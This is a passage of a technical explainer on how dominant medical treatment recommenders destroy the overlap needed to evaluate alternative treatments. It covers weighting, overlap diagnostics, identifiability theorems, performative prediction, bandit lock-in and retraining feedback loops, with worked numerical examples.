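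In some cases, the earlier overlap may not have been real. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) points out that when there is unmeasured confounding, the data cannot confirm overlap across all the factors that influenced the choice of treatment. Patients who look alike in the records may have received different treatments, A or B, because each doctor knew an unrecorded fact that made the choice certain.

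The objection is correct where doctors chose B almost entirely because of patients' unrecorded prospects, since the old comparison was already biased and uniform treatment loses little. It is wrong where habit or location decided a good share of cases. In the heart attack study by Stukel, Fisher and their colleagues, the estimate that came close to the trials relied on differences in treatment between regions. A recommender that made every region treat alike would have removed those differences. In the last-resort example, the old records were confounded, but the error was 0.3 points instead of 27.

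### Repeated decisions

Many patients face a series of treatment decisions, and a comparison of two courses of treatment needs overlap at every step. The weight for a patient's whole history is the product of the weights for each decision:

w = 1 / [ P(t₁ | h₁) × P(t₂ | h₂) × … × P(tₖ | hₖ) ]

where t is the treatment chosen at each decision and h is everything recorded up to that point. Researchers usually use a stabilized version, which puts the probability of each choice given only the earlier treatments in the numerator. That makes the weights less extreme but, as Spreafico notes, they can still become huge when a probability in the denominator is close to zero.

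Suppose researchers want to study patients who receive B at three visits in a row when the recommender suggests A each time. If the chance of departing from the advice is 0.05 at each visit, the chance of three departures is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A year's 10,000 patients would include one or two such patients. Before the recommender, when the chance of receiving B was 0.3 at each visit, there would have been about 270.

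That calculation treats the visits as independent. A doctor who departs from the advice once will probably do so again, so more patients would stay on B throughout. In the extreme case, one doctor in twenty always prescribes B, and 5% of patients stay on it for the whole course. The analyst would then have enough patients, but would be comparing those of a few independent-minded doctors with everyone else's.

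The best-known medical illustration predates today's recommenders. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, an algorithm chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained it on 80% of the patients and used the remaining 3,855 to estimate how well its policy would have worked, repeating the random split 50 times. (The review by Smit and colleagues describes the 3,855 as the dataset to which the algorithm was applied, but they were only the test set.)

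Because the policy prescribed exactly one combination at each step, a patient's record could count only if the doctors had chosen that combination every time. On average, 25 of the 3,855 patients qualified. Gottesman and colleagues called this the effective sample size, although it is a count of patients with non-zero weights. The formula given earlier would usually give a lower figure, and never a higher one. Even when they tested a policy that always made doctors' most common choice for patients in the same condition, only 167 patients qualified.

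The matching patients were also atypical. Those whose treatment matched the learned policy averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals in intensive care, about 15 hours, compared with 13 intervals for patients overall. Short stays involve fewer decisions and so fewer chances of a mismatch. The same selection made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appear better than every other policy, including the doctors' own, under one standard estimator. The only patients who matched that policy were well enough to need neither treatment. Other estimators, which did not rescale the weights, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range.

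More records would not necessarily have solved this. Smit and colleagues observe that additional patients raise the effective sample size only if their doctors treated them according to the policy being evaluated. If doctors follow a dominant recommender's advice 95% of the time over 13 decisions, about half of all patients will match its policy at every decision. A rival policy that differs at just three of those decisions would match at most about one patient in 13,000. The records would therefore be nearly worthless for evaluating the rival, even though they would be ample for evaluating the existing policy.

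### Why richer records make it harder

Extra detail in the records weakens overlap because it makes the doctor's choice easier to predict. D'Amour and colleagues worked out how predictable that choice can be before overlap fails. If every patient's propensity score lies between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero, no model can predict the treatment correctly more than 1 − η of the time. So if a model predicts treatment from the record with 99% accuracy, some patients must have scores of at most 0.01 or at least 0.99.

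When one recommender dominates, a model is likely to predict accurately which treatment most patients received. The recommender's advice depends on information about the patient, much of it in the record, so the model can learn to imitate it. This applies even when the recommender suggests each treatment to half of all patients.

If overlap holds in data with many patient characteristics, the two treatment groups must also be more alike than they usually are. Suppose half of patients receive each treatment, all scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the record holds p characteristics that are independent within each group. The theorem then limits the average gap between the groups to about 2.7/√p standard deviations. With 100 characteristics the limit is 0.27, and with 10,000 it is 0.027, which is close to what a randomized trial would produce. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference*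 (2023) calls this a strong requirement for observational studies. Real characteristics are strongly correlated (blood pressure at noon and at one o'clock, for example), which loosens the limit, sometimes considerably.

Analysts can drop patients with extreme propensity scores, but this changes the estimand, and in rich data they may have to drop nearly everyone. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of patients with scores between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy)/η, where accuracy is how often the best possible predictor of treatment is right. If that accuracy is 99% and the analyst wants scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the analyst must drop at least 90% of the patients.

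Adjusting for fewer characteristics can work better than excluding patients. If a characteristic influences treatment but has no other connection with the outcome, such as which clinic adopted the recommender first, adjusting for it only makes treatment more predictable. Leaving it out restores some overlap without adding confounding. But most of a recommender's inputs are there because they bear on prognosis, and leaving those out brings the confounding back.

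### How analysts detect weak overlap

Researchers usually check overlap by graphing the estimated propensity scores for the two treatment groups. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) gives an example of good overlap, in which the scores run from 0.044 to 0.759 and neither group is effectively absent anywhere in that range. A gap in the graph can be due to chance or to a propensity model that fits the sample too closely.

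Some researchers summarize the graph with an overlap coefficient, the area that the two curves share. *Toward a practical handbook for choosing among causal inference methods* writes it as the integral of the smaller of the two densities at each point, so it runs from 0 for groups with no scores in common to 1 for identical distributions. The coefficient can be high even when very few patients receive B. If a recommender leaves 0.3% of every kind of patient on B, everybody has a score of 0.003. The two distributions are then identical and the coefficient is 1, although only 30 patients remain on B. Scaling the curves to the same area also hides how small that group is. The analyst has to look at where the scores lie and how many patients each group contains.

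Graphs of scores also don't show which patients lack a comparison. In *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021) divide the scores into 100 bins, look for bins where only one group appears, and test whether chance could explain the absence. A decision tree then describes the affected patients in simple rules. They tested the method on data from a company's email campaign, after deleting a segment of recipients defined by profile age and time since the last message. The algorithm recovered the rule that defined the segment. Because it searches for empty bins, it too would miss a treatment that had become rare everywhere without vanishing.

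The positivity regression tree (PoRT) suits that case better. It repeatedly splits patients by characteristics and flags any subgroup in which the share receiving one of the treatments falls below a threshold. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) explains that the analyst has to choose this threshold in advance and can ignore very small subgroups, such as those with less than 1% of the sample. PoRT would flag the running example at 435 patients on B with a threshold of 5% but not with one of 1%, so the choice needs a justification. *Is Checking for Sequential Positivity Violations Getting You Down?* (2025) extends the search to repeated decisions.

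The method in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) works without a propensity model. For each patient and each treatment of interest, it counts how many similar patients received that treatment. An identical patient counts as one "effective data point", and less similar patients count for less. As a rule of thumb, a patient who differs by one standard deviation in a single characteristic, such as weight, counts as half a data point. If all patients are alike, as in the running example, the count for B is the number of patients who got it.

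Researchers applied the method to 58 children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda, to see whether they could estimate from the data what would happen if every child had a certain concentration of the drug efavirenz in the blood. At 1 milligram per litre, the lower end of the target range, four children had fewer than 1.4 effective data points each. Three of those were the only children who had not taken their medicine reliably. When the researchers also grouped the children by how fast their bodies break down the drug, the slow group had almost no data to support an estimate at that concentration. At standard doses their levels stay too high, so a larger study of the same kind would not have filled the gap.

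The count depends on how similar the analyst requires patients to be, and it works poorly with detailed records. Ring and Schomaker give the example of two patients who match on 99 of 100 variables and differ only in sex. The basic version of the method would treat neither patient as informative about the other, so they suggest limiting how much any single difference can reduce the count. The method doesn't use patients' outcomes, so a hospital could run it every month after introducing a recommender and see support for B disappearing long before it knew which patients had survived.

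## What records cannot show once the alternative is never given

As long as a few typical patients still receive B, more years of records will eventually show how well it works. Once nobody receives it, further years add only patients on A, so the records cannot identify B's effect, however large the sample.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose B is a new drug that reaches the market after the recommender has become dominant, so no older records of B exist. Coverage and deference are both 1, and the system suggests A to everyone. Of 10,000 similar patients, 1,000 die within a year. These facts are consistent with at least two very different situations.

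| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality on A | 10% | 10% |
| Mortality on B | 5% | 20% |
| Deaths recorded on A | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Deaths recorded on B | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Result of moving everyone to B | 500 fewer deaths | 1,000 more deaths |

The records are the same in both worlds, so any method of analyzing them must give the same answer in both. An estimate of 5% for mortality on B is right in World 1 and wrong by 15 percentage points in World 2. An estimate of 12.5% reduces the largest possible error to 7.5 points but is wrong by that much in both worlds. With ten million patients, the analyst would know mortality on A to within about 0.02 points and still know nothing about B. An algorithm that uses random numbers might produce a different answer on each run, but any given answer would be as likely in one world as in the other.

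*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a general test. The data identify the average effect only if no two worlds that fit the analyst's assumptions have different average effects but produce the same records. The records could differ in the mix of patients, or in how often a given kind of patient receives B and has a given outcome. The two worlds in the table have the same patients, and nobody receives B in either, so the test fails. To pass it, the analyst needs outside knowledge that rules out one of the worlds, such as results from a trial of B.

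Patients in World 1 probably wouldn't notice that the recommender was treating them badly, although Weisenthal expects patients to notice if a system trained on inadequate records does this, because it will harm them. The recommender's advice leads to 500 avoidable deaths among 10,000 patients, but doctors have come to expect 10% mortality from the disease.

### When the rule uses both treatments

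A recommender can also eliminate overlap even if it prescribes every available drug. In precision medicine, for example, a tumour's mutations may determine which drug the patient gets. In *Causal Inference with Multiple Versions of Treatment and Application to Personalized Medicine*, Béal and Latouche (2020) developed methods for using existing data to judge whether such a rule beats standard treatment or doctors' own choices. They warn that the methods fail if the variables the rule uses fully determined past treatment. Each molecular profile would then appear in the data with only one drug, and nobody could tell from the data how those patients would have done on another.

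Patients with the same mutations might have received different drugs because doctors also considered something else. Béal and Latouche caution that this other factor would then be an unmeasured confounder. That is true if it affects the outcome, but some factors may not. For example, they mention that medical centres may have different lists of available drugs.

Béal and Latouche's test data avoided the problem in a way that hospital records cannot. Other researchers had implanted pieces of each patient's tumour in several mice and given the mice different drugs, so Béal and Latouche knew how each of 88 suitable tumours had responded to all three drugs they were comparing. They imitated ordinary records by hiding all but one response per tumour, and created the overlap by choosing at random which one to keep.

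### A theorem about deterministic predictions

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved a general result about performative prediction, in which using a model changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, for example, it may charge more interest and so make default more likely. In their setting, a model f turns a person's features x into an output f(x), and the outcome Y depends on both the features and the output. They want to know

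M(x, t) = E[Y | X = x, do(output = t)]

where "do" means that someone sets the output to t regardless of what the model would have produced. If clinicians always follow a recommender, the output is the treatment, and M(x, B) is the mortality that patients of kind x would have on B.

The theorem applies when f is deterministic, so that the same features always lead to the same output. If the output affects the outcome at all, data collected under f do not in general identify M. The proof constructs a rival function

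h(x, t) = M(x, f(x))

which ignores t and returns the outcome under whatever f assigns. Everyone in the data received f(x), so h fits the data exactly as well as M does. The two disagree only when a new model assigns something else. In the two-worlds example f always assigns A, so h gives B a mortality of 10%. The records are thus always compatible with the claim that the choice of treatment makes no difference.

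If clinicians sometimes reject the advice, the recommendation and the treatment have separate effects. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) builds this distinction into its method. When clinicians do reject the advice, some patients may receive B even though the system never recommends it. The theorem then no longer rules out comparing the treatments, but the analyst again has to ask why those patients got B.

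Evaluating one particular new policy takes less than full overlap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues define a condition called output overlap: for every kind of patient, the old model must have had some chance of producing any output that the new one might produce. For two treatments this means

P(old policy gives t | X = x) > 0 whenever P(new policy gives t | X = x) > 0

Suppose the old policy gave mild patients only drug A and severe patients either A or B. Its records could support an evaluation of giving B to every severe patient, but not of giving B to mild ones. If the old policy always gave A, it is the only policy that meets the condition.

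### Three ways around the theorem

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the data do identify M: randomized outputs, an overparameterized model and discrete outputs. In each, the analyst needs to know what the model produced for each person. A hospital will often lack this information if doctors consult a recommender on their own phones.

Randomized outputs require the fewest assumptions. If a system sometimes recommends A and sometimes B to the same kind of patient, for reasons unrelated to the patient's prognosis, the analyst can compare the two groups without assuming anything about how risk varies with age or severity. But the results apply only to outputs that had a chance of occurring. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) explain in *Actions Have Consequences* that comparing outcomes across a model's ordinary outputs cannot replace randomization, because those outputs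 depend on people's features.

The randomness in language models' answers may not help much, since a model can vary its wording and still recommend A every time. When the advice does change, it may be because a worried doctor described the patient differently, which would bring confounding back. Developers could randomize recommendations deliberately, but this would disadvantage some patients or limit the doctor's freedom of choice. Measurement error is another possible source of randomness. It can put two patients with the same true blood pressure on opposite sides of a treatment cutoff, and an analyst who knows how such errors behave can use this variation to compare treatments.

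An overparameterized model, in the sense used here, is more complex than the relationship between people's features and their outcomes. Suppose risk depends on a patient's age x and on a drug dose t that a model calculates from age:

risk = αx + βt, where t = γx² + ξx

Apart from the drug's effect, risk rises in a straight line with age, so any curve in the recorded risks must come from the dose. The analyst can work out β, the effect of the drug, from the size of that curve. If γ is zero, the dose also follows a straight line with age, so the analyst cannot separate their effects.

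To use this method, the analyst must know that risk without the drug follows a straight line, or at least something simpler than the model's formula. That is hard to defend in medicine, since mortality rises along a curve with age. The drug's effect must also simply add to the patient's other risks, which excludes a drug that works better in severe cases. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that a mismatch in complexity is plausible because there is no reason for the effect of a prediction to resemble the effect of the features. But developers often fit medical recommenders to the same risk factors and outcomes that the analyst is studying, so some resemblance is likely.

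Discrete outputs can help estimate treatment effects because a system that must choose between A and B switches abruptly, while health usually changes gradually. Suppose it recommends A below age 70 and B from 70 onwards, everyone complies, and mortality is 12% just below the cutoff and 10% just above it. If nothing else changes at 70, B lowers mortality by about two percentage points compared with A at that age. This is a regression discontinuity design, which economists have long used.

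Applying the result to 40-year-olds requires a further assumption. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the effects of features and output are separable, which here means that B changes everyone's risk by the same amount. Cai and colleagues show that a weaker assumption can be enough, for instance that average outcomes on each treatment follow a polynomial in the patients' characteristics. Either way, the assumption cannot be checked against the records of 40-year-olds, because none of them received B.

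Narita and Yata extended the cutoff idea to algorithms with many inputs. They applied it to American relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, where a fixed rule determined eligibility. In a simple regression, each extra $1 million appeared to let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they compared hospitals close to the eligibility boundary, the increase disappeared. To make this comparison, they had to know the rule and be able to run it on new inputs.

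A simple medical algorithm might meet those requirements. If Utah's acne software switches products at a fixed score and the company keeps the scores, researchers could compare patients on either side of that score. A language model that reads free-text notes and changes with every update has no boundary that an outside analyst could easily find. A recommender that gives A to everyone has no boundary. Narita and Yata exclude such algorithms as trivial, but a dominant recommender could behave this way for a particular disease.

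### How far off predictions can be

An analyst could ignore treatment and predict outcomes from patients' features alone. This works until the policy changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated the minimum damage for the case in which the outcome is some function of the features plus α times the model's output. If error is measured as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, switching from the old model to a new one adds

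extra error = α² × d²

where d² is the average squared difference between the two models' outputs. For other common measures of error they prove a lower bound of the same form. The damage therefore grows with the strength of the output's effect and with the distance between the models.

In the two worlds, the outcome is each patient's risk of death, and treatment is coded as 0 for A and 1 for B. If a new policy gives B to a random half of patients, d² is ½. In World 2, B adds 10 points of risk, so the extra error is 10² × ½ = 50 squared percentage points. The old predictor still predicts a 10% risk for everyone, which is correct for the half on A and 10 points too low for the half on B. In World 1, the extra error is 5² × ½ = 12.5. While everyone stays on A, d is zero and the predictor makes no error in either world.

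Recording the model's output doesn't necessarily help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this using census data on about 200,000 Californians, with simulated effects of an income prediction added. When the prediction came from a deterministic linear model, including it as a feature made later predictions worse than leaving it out. The fitted model assigned the whole outcome to the prediction, although people's own characteristics caused part of the outcome, because both explanations fitted the data equally well.

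The problem disappeared when the researchers added noise to the outputs, gave the old model squared terms, or rounded its outputs to four values. But they had simulated outcomes that met the assumptions, so the experiment cannot show whether real medical outcomes meet them.

### Why software still prints an estimate

Propensity score weighting cannot produce an estimate for B unless some patients received it. Many analysts instead fit an outcome model, which predicts outcomes from treatment and patient characteristics, and use it to estimate what would happen if everyone took B. Such a model will usually produce an estimate even for patients unlike any who received B.

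Suppose a recommender gives treatment B only to younger patients. Of those on B, 4% of 50-year-olds and 6% of 60-year-olds die. All 80-year-olds receive treatment A, and 12% of them die. Three standard models fitted to the patients on B would predict different death rates for 80-year-olds on B.

| Model | How it reaches age 80 | Predicted mortality on B | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | Reuses the figure for 60-year-olds | 6% | 6 points lower |
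| Linear regression | Continues a straight line | 10% | 2 points lower |
| Logistic regression | Continues a straight line in the log odds of death | 13% | 1 point higher |

All three models fit the recorded deaths on B perfectly, but they give different answers about which drug is better for 80-year-olds. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals without resolving this difference. With 100,000 patients on B at each of the two younger ages, the 95% confidence interval would run from 9.5% to 10.5% for the linear model and from 11.9% to 14.2% for the logistic one. Each interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that its model has the wrong form.

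According to *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences*, extrapolation of this kind gives a consistent estimate, one that approaches the truth as the sample grows, if the outcome model is correct both where overlap holds and where it fails. But the data can test the model only where overlap holds. Some methods instead use the effect estimated in other patients. A study of kidney failure, *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, describes its method as filling empty cells by assuming that the effect is the same whatever the patient's other characteristics.

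How the record stores a characteristic can affect whether the analyst notices the gap. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives the example of a model built at a hospital that treats no tumours in a certain part of the throat. If the model uses tumour location, it cannot make predictions for patients with such tumours, so the gap is obvious. But age enters the formula as a number, so a model built on adults will still produce a prediction for a 16-year-old, and the analyst may miss the gap.

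If nobody received B, the treatment column has the same value for every patient, so a regression tree cannot split on it. The tree then predicts the same mortality for B as for A, which is 10% in the two-worlds example. This is the rival function h from the proof, and it is wrong in both worlds. A Bayesian model, which combines data with a prior estimate, would return the prior for B unchanged. A reader might not realize that neither prediction is based on patients who received B. Of the 79 intensive care studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed, only 20 reported any check for violations of positivity.

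## How retraining on the new records preserves the deployed policy

Developers regularly retrain models on recent records, which could in principle correct a bad estimate for B, but a dominant recommender influences what those records contain. It recommends A to a certain kind of patient, clinicians prescribe A, and the hospital records how those patients fared on A. The retrained system again compares a well-supported estimate for A with an old estimate for B, and usually recommends A again. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a model feedback loop and give the example of a lender whose data come to include only approved loans, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

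### Errors that last

Suppose hospitals treat 500 patients a year in some subgroup, and that mortality among them is 10% on A and 5% on B. Thousands of records support the figure for A. B is a newer drug, and only 20 of these patients have ever received it. On average one of the 20 would die, but the chance of three or more deaths is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ − 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.075

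Recorded mortality on B would then be at least 15%, and a system that always recommends the treatment with the lower recorded mortality would stop recommending B. If every clinician follows the advice, next year's records will contain 500 more patients on A and no new patients on B, so retraining will not change the estimate for B that year or in any later year.

Luck can also make a bad drug look good. If B's true mortality were 20%, there would be a 6.9% chance of at most one death among the first 20 patients, in which case the system would recommend B to everyone. The two mistakes are about equally likely but have very different consequences.

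| | B underrated | B overrated |
|---|---|---|
| True mortality on B (A: 10%) | 5% | 20% |
| Deaths among the first 20 patients | 3 or more | 0 or 1 |
| Chance of this | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients on B in the following year | 0 | 500 |
| Recorded mortality on B after that year | Still 15% or more | About 19% |
| Avoidable deaths | 25 every year | 50 in the first year, then none |

Overrating one drug causes more deaths at first, but giving it to 500 people produces the evidence against it. Underrating the other causes fewer deaths each year, but they continue because the records contain no evidence of the error. The two death tolls are equal after two years, and after ten years the underrating has caused 250 deaths.

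More early records would make the error much less likely. With 200 patients on B instead of 20, the chance that recorded mortality exceeds 10% is about 0.1%. But a system that tailors its advice divides patients into many subgroups, each with few records. Among 100 subgroups like this one, each with 20 patients on B, it would probably stop recommending the better drug in seven or eight.

Frequent retraining adds to the risk. If B is still in use after the first comparison and the developer retrains once a year, data from the next 500 patients will almost certainly show that B is better. If the system updates after every patient, a short run of deaths can make it drop B before much evidence has built up. If it drops B as soon as recorded mortality passes 10%, the chance that it will eventually do so is about 24%.

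A proof in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) depends on the same fact, that an option's score cannot change while nobody selects it. The recommender could therefore switch back to B only if recorded mortality on A rose above B's old figure, or if evidence came from another source, such as a trial.

The error can also disappear if some clinicians keep prescribing B. Suppose 30% of clinicians would choose B without the recommender, and that coverage is 0.9 and deference 0.95, as in an earlier example. About 22 of the 500 patients would still get B each year. If 3 of the first 20 patients on B had died and the 22 new ones were typical, recorded mortality on B would fall on average from 15% to just under 10% within a year. Permanent lock-in therefore requires either almost complete control over treatment or a drug that few doctors would have chosen anyway.

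### Incomplete learning

Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, a name that comes from slot machines. Someone repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and learns how rewarding an arm is only by trying it. A greedy algorithm always takes the arm with the best record so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the simplest way for it to fail. The algorithm tries each arm once, the best arm happens to give no reward while another does, and the algorithm never tries the best arm again. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general results on such failures.

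This can happen even when an algorithm plans ahead and considers the value of information to later patients, which a greedy algorithm ignores. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who is unsure which of two prices earns more and who values future profits less than present ones. Even with the best possible plan, the seller may settle permanently on the worse price, because further testing eventually costs more than it seems likely to earn. Economists call this incomplete learning. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, proved that it occurs in a wider class of problems.

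That result depends on discounting the future. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites Kelly's 1981 proof that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning. A health system that cared as much about patients 20 years from now as about today's patients would therefore have a stronger reason to keep testing B than a company that expects to replace its product in three years.

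Slivkins and colleagues also showed that, for problems with a finite list of possible facts, a greedy algorithm can get stuck on the wrong arm exactly when there is a decoy. A decoy is an alternative account of the facts in which the wrong arm is best and has the same average outcome as it does in reality. In the subgroup, true mortality is 10% on A and 5% on B. An account with 10% on A and 15% on B is a decoy, because it makes A the better drug and matches the death rate that hospitals observe on A. Once everyone receives A, the records fit both accounts equally well.

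If a decoy exists, there is some starting data (one observation per arm is enough) from which the greedy algorithm has a positive chance of choosing the wrong arm forever. The expected loss then grows in proportion to time:

expected loss ≥ number of later patients × chance of getting stuck × difference between the arms

In the subgroup, this comes to 500 × 0.075 × 0.05, or about 1.9 deaths a year, averaged over cases where the system gets stuck and cases where it doesn't. The theorem guarantees only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and Slivkins and colleagues note that this chance may be very small.

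Without a decoy, the greedy algorithm eventually finds the best arm. For example, if doctors knew that the mortality rates for treatments A and B added up to 15%, they could infer from a 10% rate on A that B's rate was 5%, but doctors rarely have such knowledge.

Differences between patients are a more realistic safeguard. If a recommender gives B to older patients and A to younger ones, and a simple formula correctly describes how each drug's effect varies with age, results in one group improve the estimates for the other. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy algorithm can succeed when patients are varied enough and outcomes follow a linear formula. If the only assumption is that similar patients have similar outcomes, the algorithm can fail in almost every case. Differences between patients also don't help if the system recommends A to all kinds of patients.

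### Why a stable model need not be a good policy

The framework of performative prediction offers another way to describe lock-in. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use it. A model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on the data that result from its own use:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

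A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model, θ*, meets a different condition:

θ* minimizes E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

This means that no other model would have predicted better on the data that θ* produced, so retraining on those data returns θ* again.

The locked-in recommender is stable in this sense. It predicts 10% mortality on A, everyone receives A, and 10% die. Its loss, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and no other prediction for A would lower it. Its prediction for B doesn't affect the loss because nobody takes B. A model that correctly predicted 5% mortality on B would recommend B to everyone and have a loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. That model would also be stable. Which model the developer ends up with depends on how the first 20 patients on B fared.

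Even performative optimality doesn't guarantee good treatment, because it depends on the choice of loss. If the loss measures prediction error, a drug that killed every patient would allow perfect predictions. A developer could avoid this by using the number of deaths as the loss, which *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) allows. But retraining on past records would then achieve nothing, because the number of deaths in them is the same whichever model the developer fits.

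*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves with an artificial example that a stable model can be the worst one available. In one version, the model is a single number θ, deploying it makes every observation z equal to 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. If θ is 1, every observation is 0.75 and the loss is −0.25 (lower is better). A θ of 0.75 would have had a loss of −0.28 on those observations, so retraining adopts it. The observations then fall to 0.56 and the loss rises to −0.14. Each retraining lowers the loss on the latest data but raises it after deployment, and θ approaches the stable value of zero, where the loss is highest.

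Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. A recommender that picks a single treatment does not meet the condition about small changes, because all 500 patients switch to A when recorded mortality on B moves from 9.9% to 10.1%.

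Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a developer can confirm stability using the data from one model, but confirming optimality means comparing every possible model on the data it would produce. For the locked-in recommender, that would include data from patients on B.

### Hardt's stable signals

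Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who introduced performative prediction, published a more optimistic theory of retraining in July 2026. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes depend partly on the model's prediction f and partly on a stable signal f*, which the model cannot influence:

E[Y | X] = αf*(X) + βf(X)

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. The stable signal is the video's quality. The prediction matters too because the platform gives more prominence to videos that it expects people to watch. If the developer retrains with a penalty δ on large predictions, the next model is

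f_next = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

If α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and there is no penalty, the platform's influence is nine times as strong as quality. Each retraining still closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and f*, so only 12% of the original error remains after 20 rounds. If β were 2, predictions would grow without limit without a penalty, but with a penalty of 4 they would converge to one thirtieth of f*. The platform would then rank the videos correctly, although its predicted watch times would be wrong.

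The theorem requires some stable signal, so α must be above zero. Outcomes, or a suitable transformation of them, must depend linearly on the prediction, and the developer may need a penalty or rescaling to control the feedback. Hardt also assumes common support, meaning that every kind of case still appears in the data, however rarely.

If a case is a patient together with a treatment, the locked-in recommender violates common support. Patients on B never appear in the new records, so retraining can leave the predictions for them at any value. If a case is just a patient, common support may hold, and retraining may well converge to a stable signal, but that signal would cover only how patients fare on A.

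Hardt also shows that a developer can calculate the strength of the feedback by retraining twice and comparing the second change in the predictions with the first. This doesn't help with a locked-in model either, because its predictions have stopped changing.

The theory is more useful for a recommender that imitates doctors' choices instead of comparing outcomes. Hardt analyses language models that retrain on a mixture of fresh data and their own output. If a share λ of the data comes from the previous model, each retraining multiplies the remaining error by λ, which corresponds to cd in the formula from the section on coverage and deference. Suppose a system with coverage of 0.9 and deference of 0.95 never recommends B in the first year, then each year recommends it as often as it appeared in the previous year's records. B's share of patients would rise from 4.35% in the first year to 16%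 in the fifth and 24% in the tenth, approaching the original 30%.

This recovery depends on the system recommending B in proportion to B's use. If the system always recommends the most common treatment, it will never suggest B, and B's share will stay at 4.35%. If coverage and deference are both 1, there is no fresh data and the model does not change. Even a full recovery would only restore doctors' old habits, which may have been wrong.

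### Naive updating of risk scores

Retraining can introduce bias even when every treatment remains in use. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied scores that help doctors decide which patients need attention. The first score, ρ₀, estimates a patient's risk under ordinary care, E[Y | X]. Doctors see it and act on it, so a second score fitted to the new records estimates

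E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)]

which is the risk when doctors have already responded to the first score. If the second score simply replaces the first, doctors lose the warning that was keeping the risk down. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. In one of their examples, a score reveals that a certain drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take patients off it. A new score that links patients' original prescriptions to their later admissions would underestimate the danger of the drug.

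Repeated updates can make the score swing back and forth. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% without intervention, and doctors lower it by half of the score they see. The first score is 40%, so doctors cut the risk to 20%. The second score is therefore 20%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 30%. After a third score of 30%, the next scores are 25% and 27.5%, and they settle near 26.7%, where the score equals the patient's risk after doctors respond to it. If doctors instead lowered the risk by the full score, the score would keep alternating between 40% and 0%.

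Liley and colleagues proved that both patterns can occur when a higher score always leads to more intervention and analysts use only the latest outcomes, without records of what doctors changed. Even when the scores converge, they don't generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes possible with the available resources.

These swings differ from lock-in because a score that is too low leads doctors to do less, and the danger reappears in the records. Patients suffer until the next update raises the score. In lock-in, doctors have abandoned the treatment, so the records contain no evidence of the mistake.

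### A hypothetical case in intensive care

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which each update would make the estimate worse. The case concerns ECMO, in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. Because ECMO is scarce and carries serious risks, the imagined hospital does not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

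A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital follows the model and denies ECMO to such patients, who die. The developer retrains the model on these deaths, and it now predicts 0% survival. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no transplant patients on it whose outcomes could show the improvement.

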